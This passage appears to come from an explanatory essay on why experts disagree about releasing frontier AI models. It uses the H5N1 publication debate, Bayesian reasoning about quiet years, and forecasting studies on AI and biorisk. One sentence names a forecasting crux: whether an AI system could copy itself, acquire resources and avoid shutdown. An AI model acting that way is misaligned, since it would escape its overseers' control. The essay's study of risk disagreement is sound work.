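| Would it help protect public health? | It might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Not soon, and the laboratory mutations might distract from those that arise in nature |
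| Is international cooperation essential? | Yes | Yes |

The members disagreed mostly about a question of fact, which was what the ferret experiments implied for a virus in people. Some may also have valued safety or scientific freedom differently, but they did not say so. More discussion of the same evidence did not settle the disagreement. Experts who see all of a developer's test results may therefore still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

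Michael Osterholm, one of the six, thought the evidence had been one-sided. In a leaked letter reported in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he accused officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of planning the meeting to lead the board to reverse itself. He wrote that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them. He also objected that the board heard from nobody who tracked the virus in the field, and he called the security briefing nearly useless. NIH rejected the charge. Osterholm did not want everything kept secret, as he had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. His research centre publishes CIDRAP News, which disclosed the connection.

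If Osterholm was right, part of the change between the votes came from who was present. OpenAI and Anthropic face a similar problem when they choose which outside testers to consult and how much time to give them.

The journals published both papers in 2012, and no one is publicly known to have misused them. That record slightly favours the majority. But the six had argued that the paper would enable someone to do harm, which is different from predicting that someone would.

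### Evidence of harm since July 2026

Claude Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July 2026, so the public has had a Mythos-class model, with filters, for five months. There is little public evidence that it has caused harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws traced to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence about harm from Fable 5 because the count covers flaws that defenders found first, and an attacker who finds a new flaw with the model has no reason to publish it.

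Victims of an attack usually can't tell which AI model, if any, helped to plan it, though Anthropic can look for misuse in its own records. Even a large increase in harm could also go unnoticed among ordinary losses. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, about $4 billion more than the year before. In the first example, Holt expected a general release with ordinary safeguards to add $100 million of harm a month, or $1.2 billion a year. Even if all of that were reported to the FBI, it would be less than a third of the 2024 increase, which happened before Mythos existed. Reed's estimate of $20 million a month would be too small to notice in the FBI's figures.

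The filters make the record harder to interpret. People who thought Mythos was never very dangerous expected a quiet five months, and so did people who thought it was very dangerous but trusted the new filters. Only people who expected the filters to fail quickly and badly should be surprised so far.

Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a cleaner test because its weights have been public since November, so anyone can remove its safeguards. If Holt is right, network break-ins at small and poorly defended organisations should rise noticeably over the next year. If Reed is right that attackers already had all the help they needed, the trend should barely change. One month is too short to tell, and the test will be less informative about building exploits, where K3.1 Pro may be weaker.

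### Why quiet years prove little

If a developer withholds a model and no harm follows, supporters think the restriction prevented the harm, and critics think there was no harm to prevent. The outcome fits both views equally well, so it should not change anyone's mind.

Mistakes of this kind are also hard to see. People notice when a release causes harm, but they usually can't find out whether a withheld model would have been safe to release. The main exception is when someone else releases an equivalent model, as the Brown students did with GPT-2.

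A release followed by a quiet year is more informative, but only a little. Suppose one expert thinks that releasing a model brings a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, and another thinks 10 percent. An observer who considers them equally likely to be right then sees a year without a disaster. The first expert gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent. The observer's confidence in the first expert should rise to

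**0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52, or 52 percent.**

After ten quiet years it would reach about 72 percent. But by then developers would have replaced the original frontier model many times, and each new model could bring a different risk.

A disaster would be much stronger evidence. If one happened in the first year, the observer should become about 91 percent confident that the second expert is right. People who are right to worry about rare catastrophes can therefore go years without a disaster that would distinguish them from people who worry needlessly.

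### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Because we learn slowly from events, some researchers ask experts for numerical forecasts and then try to find out why they differ. The most direct attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In an earlier forecasting tournament, the institute had found that specialists and generalist forecasters differed widely on threats to humanity. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group were all specialists, while the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

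At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The two groups discussed their reasons at length, but neither moved much towards the other.

The institute then had them look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Each had to have an answer by 2030. One of the stronger ones was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve in the next few years, the answers should bring their views closer together.

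An invented example shows how that could work. A concerned forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the answer will be yes, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent after a yes and 10 percent after a no. A sceptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a yes, and would put the risk at 1 percent after a yes and 0.02 percent after a no. Their current estimates of the risk are about 20 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 29 points, and a no would halve it to 10. If the true chance of a yes is 30 percent, midway between their estimates, the gap afterwards would average about 16 points, a fifth smaller than it is now. It shrinks on average only because the two expect different answers. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, the answer could still change both their minds, but they would expect the gap to stay the same on average.

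The real questions did much worse. Judging by the participants' answers, one of the best would close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. So most of the disagreement was about things nobody will observe by 2030, such as how AI and society will develop over many decades.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. According to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, who helped lead the study, even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

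A person who expects the danger in several centuries has little reason to hold back this year's model, so timing alone can lead two people who agree that AI is dangerous in the long run to disagree about releasing Mythos. But the institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, and asked them about catastrophe from AI in general, so the study cannot show how most experts differ over releasing a particular model. The disagreement over Mythos may well depend on shorter-term facts.

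### Forecasts of biological risk

The institute came closer to the release question in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). For this study, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities or if certain protections were in place.

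| Situation | Median specialist's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI reaches abilities such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same abilities, with a package of protections | about 0.4% |

The protections combined safeguards on AI models with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. By these figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk and the protections remove 1.1, or a little over 90 percent. Subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide to what any single specialist believed, but most of the specialists' worry was clearly about capable models in a world with poor protections.

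That result supports the case for release with safeguards, but part of the reduction depends on DNA suppliers screening their customers, which no AI company can make them do. A specialist who accepts every number in the table could therefore still oppose a release until governments require screening.

The participants were poor at predicting when this would happen. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Clark described this weakness after GPT-2. A conditional forecast partly avoids it, because someone can be wrong about when a model will gain an ability and still be right about how that ability would change the risk.

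More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the results of the trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

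They also estimated that the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Besides laboratory skill, an attacker needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid being caught.

Unlike the participants in *Roots of Disagreement*, these forecasters ended up much closer together, perhaps partly because they were discussing a measurable ability and an outcome only a few years away. But they saw both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and people often move towards a group's average whether or not they have learned anything. Showing half of them only the results and the other half only the forecasts would reveal which had the greater effect.

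### Questions that would separate facts from values

All three studies are about what will happen, not what a developer should do about it, so they can't show how much of the disagreement over release comes from values. The biorisk study's figures can still be used to illustrate how values affect the decision. An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. With the full package of protections, the extra risk is 0.1 points, or at least 100 expected deaths a year. If access to the models would save 500 lives a year through faster medical research, someone who simply counts lives would allow access with the package and forbid it without. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe might forbid it in both cases.

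A better study would take one real model and ask the same experts four kinds of question:

1. How much harm would you expect in the next year under internal-only use, restricted release, general release with safeguards, and open weights?
2. How much good would you expect under each, for example in serious flaws repaired?
3. Suppose that everyone accepts a fixed set of answers to the first two questions. Which option would you choose?
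4. How far would the expected harm have to rise or fall before you chose differently?

The third question removes the factual disagreement, so what remains is mostly about values. Suppose 100 experts divide evenly over a general release. Two picked at random have about a 50 percent chance of disagreeing. Suppose also that once they all accept the same facts, 80 favour release and 20 oppose it. The chance then falls to 32 percent, so differences over facts would account for a little over a third of the original disagreement.

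Answers to the fourth question would show the cut-offs that separate Ames from Bell. The study would have to describe the harm in deaths and dollars, and state the chance of a catastrophe separately. Otherwise, different forecasts of a rare disaster could be mistaken for different values.

The wording of the first question also needs care. If a developer releases only models that do well in its tests, a release is evidence that the model is fairly safe. A forecaster might therefore give a low estimate of the harm "if the company releases it" and still think that releasing it, given what is known now, would be reckless. Asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides the release would remove this problem, because the decision would then not be evidence about the model's safety.

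Experts could answer such questions before a release and state which results would change their minds. Holt and Reed could do this now for Kimi K3.1 Pro by writing down how many more small organisations they expect attackers to break into by November 2027 because of the model. They would first have to agree on who counts the break-ins and on how many there would have been without the model. The second is harder to estimate, and much of their disagreement began there.
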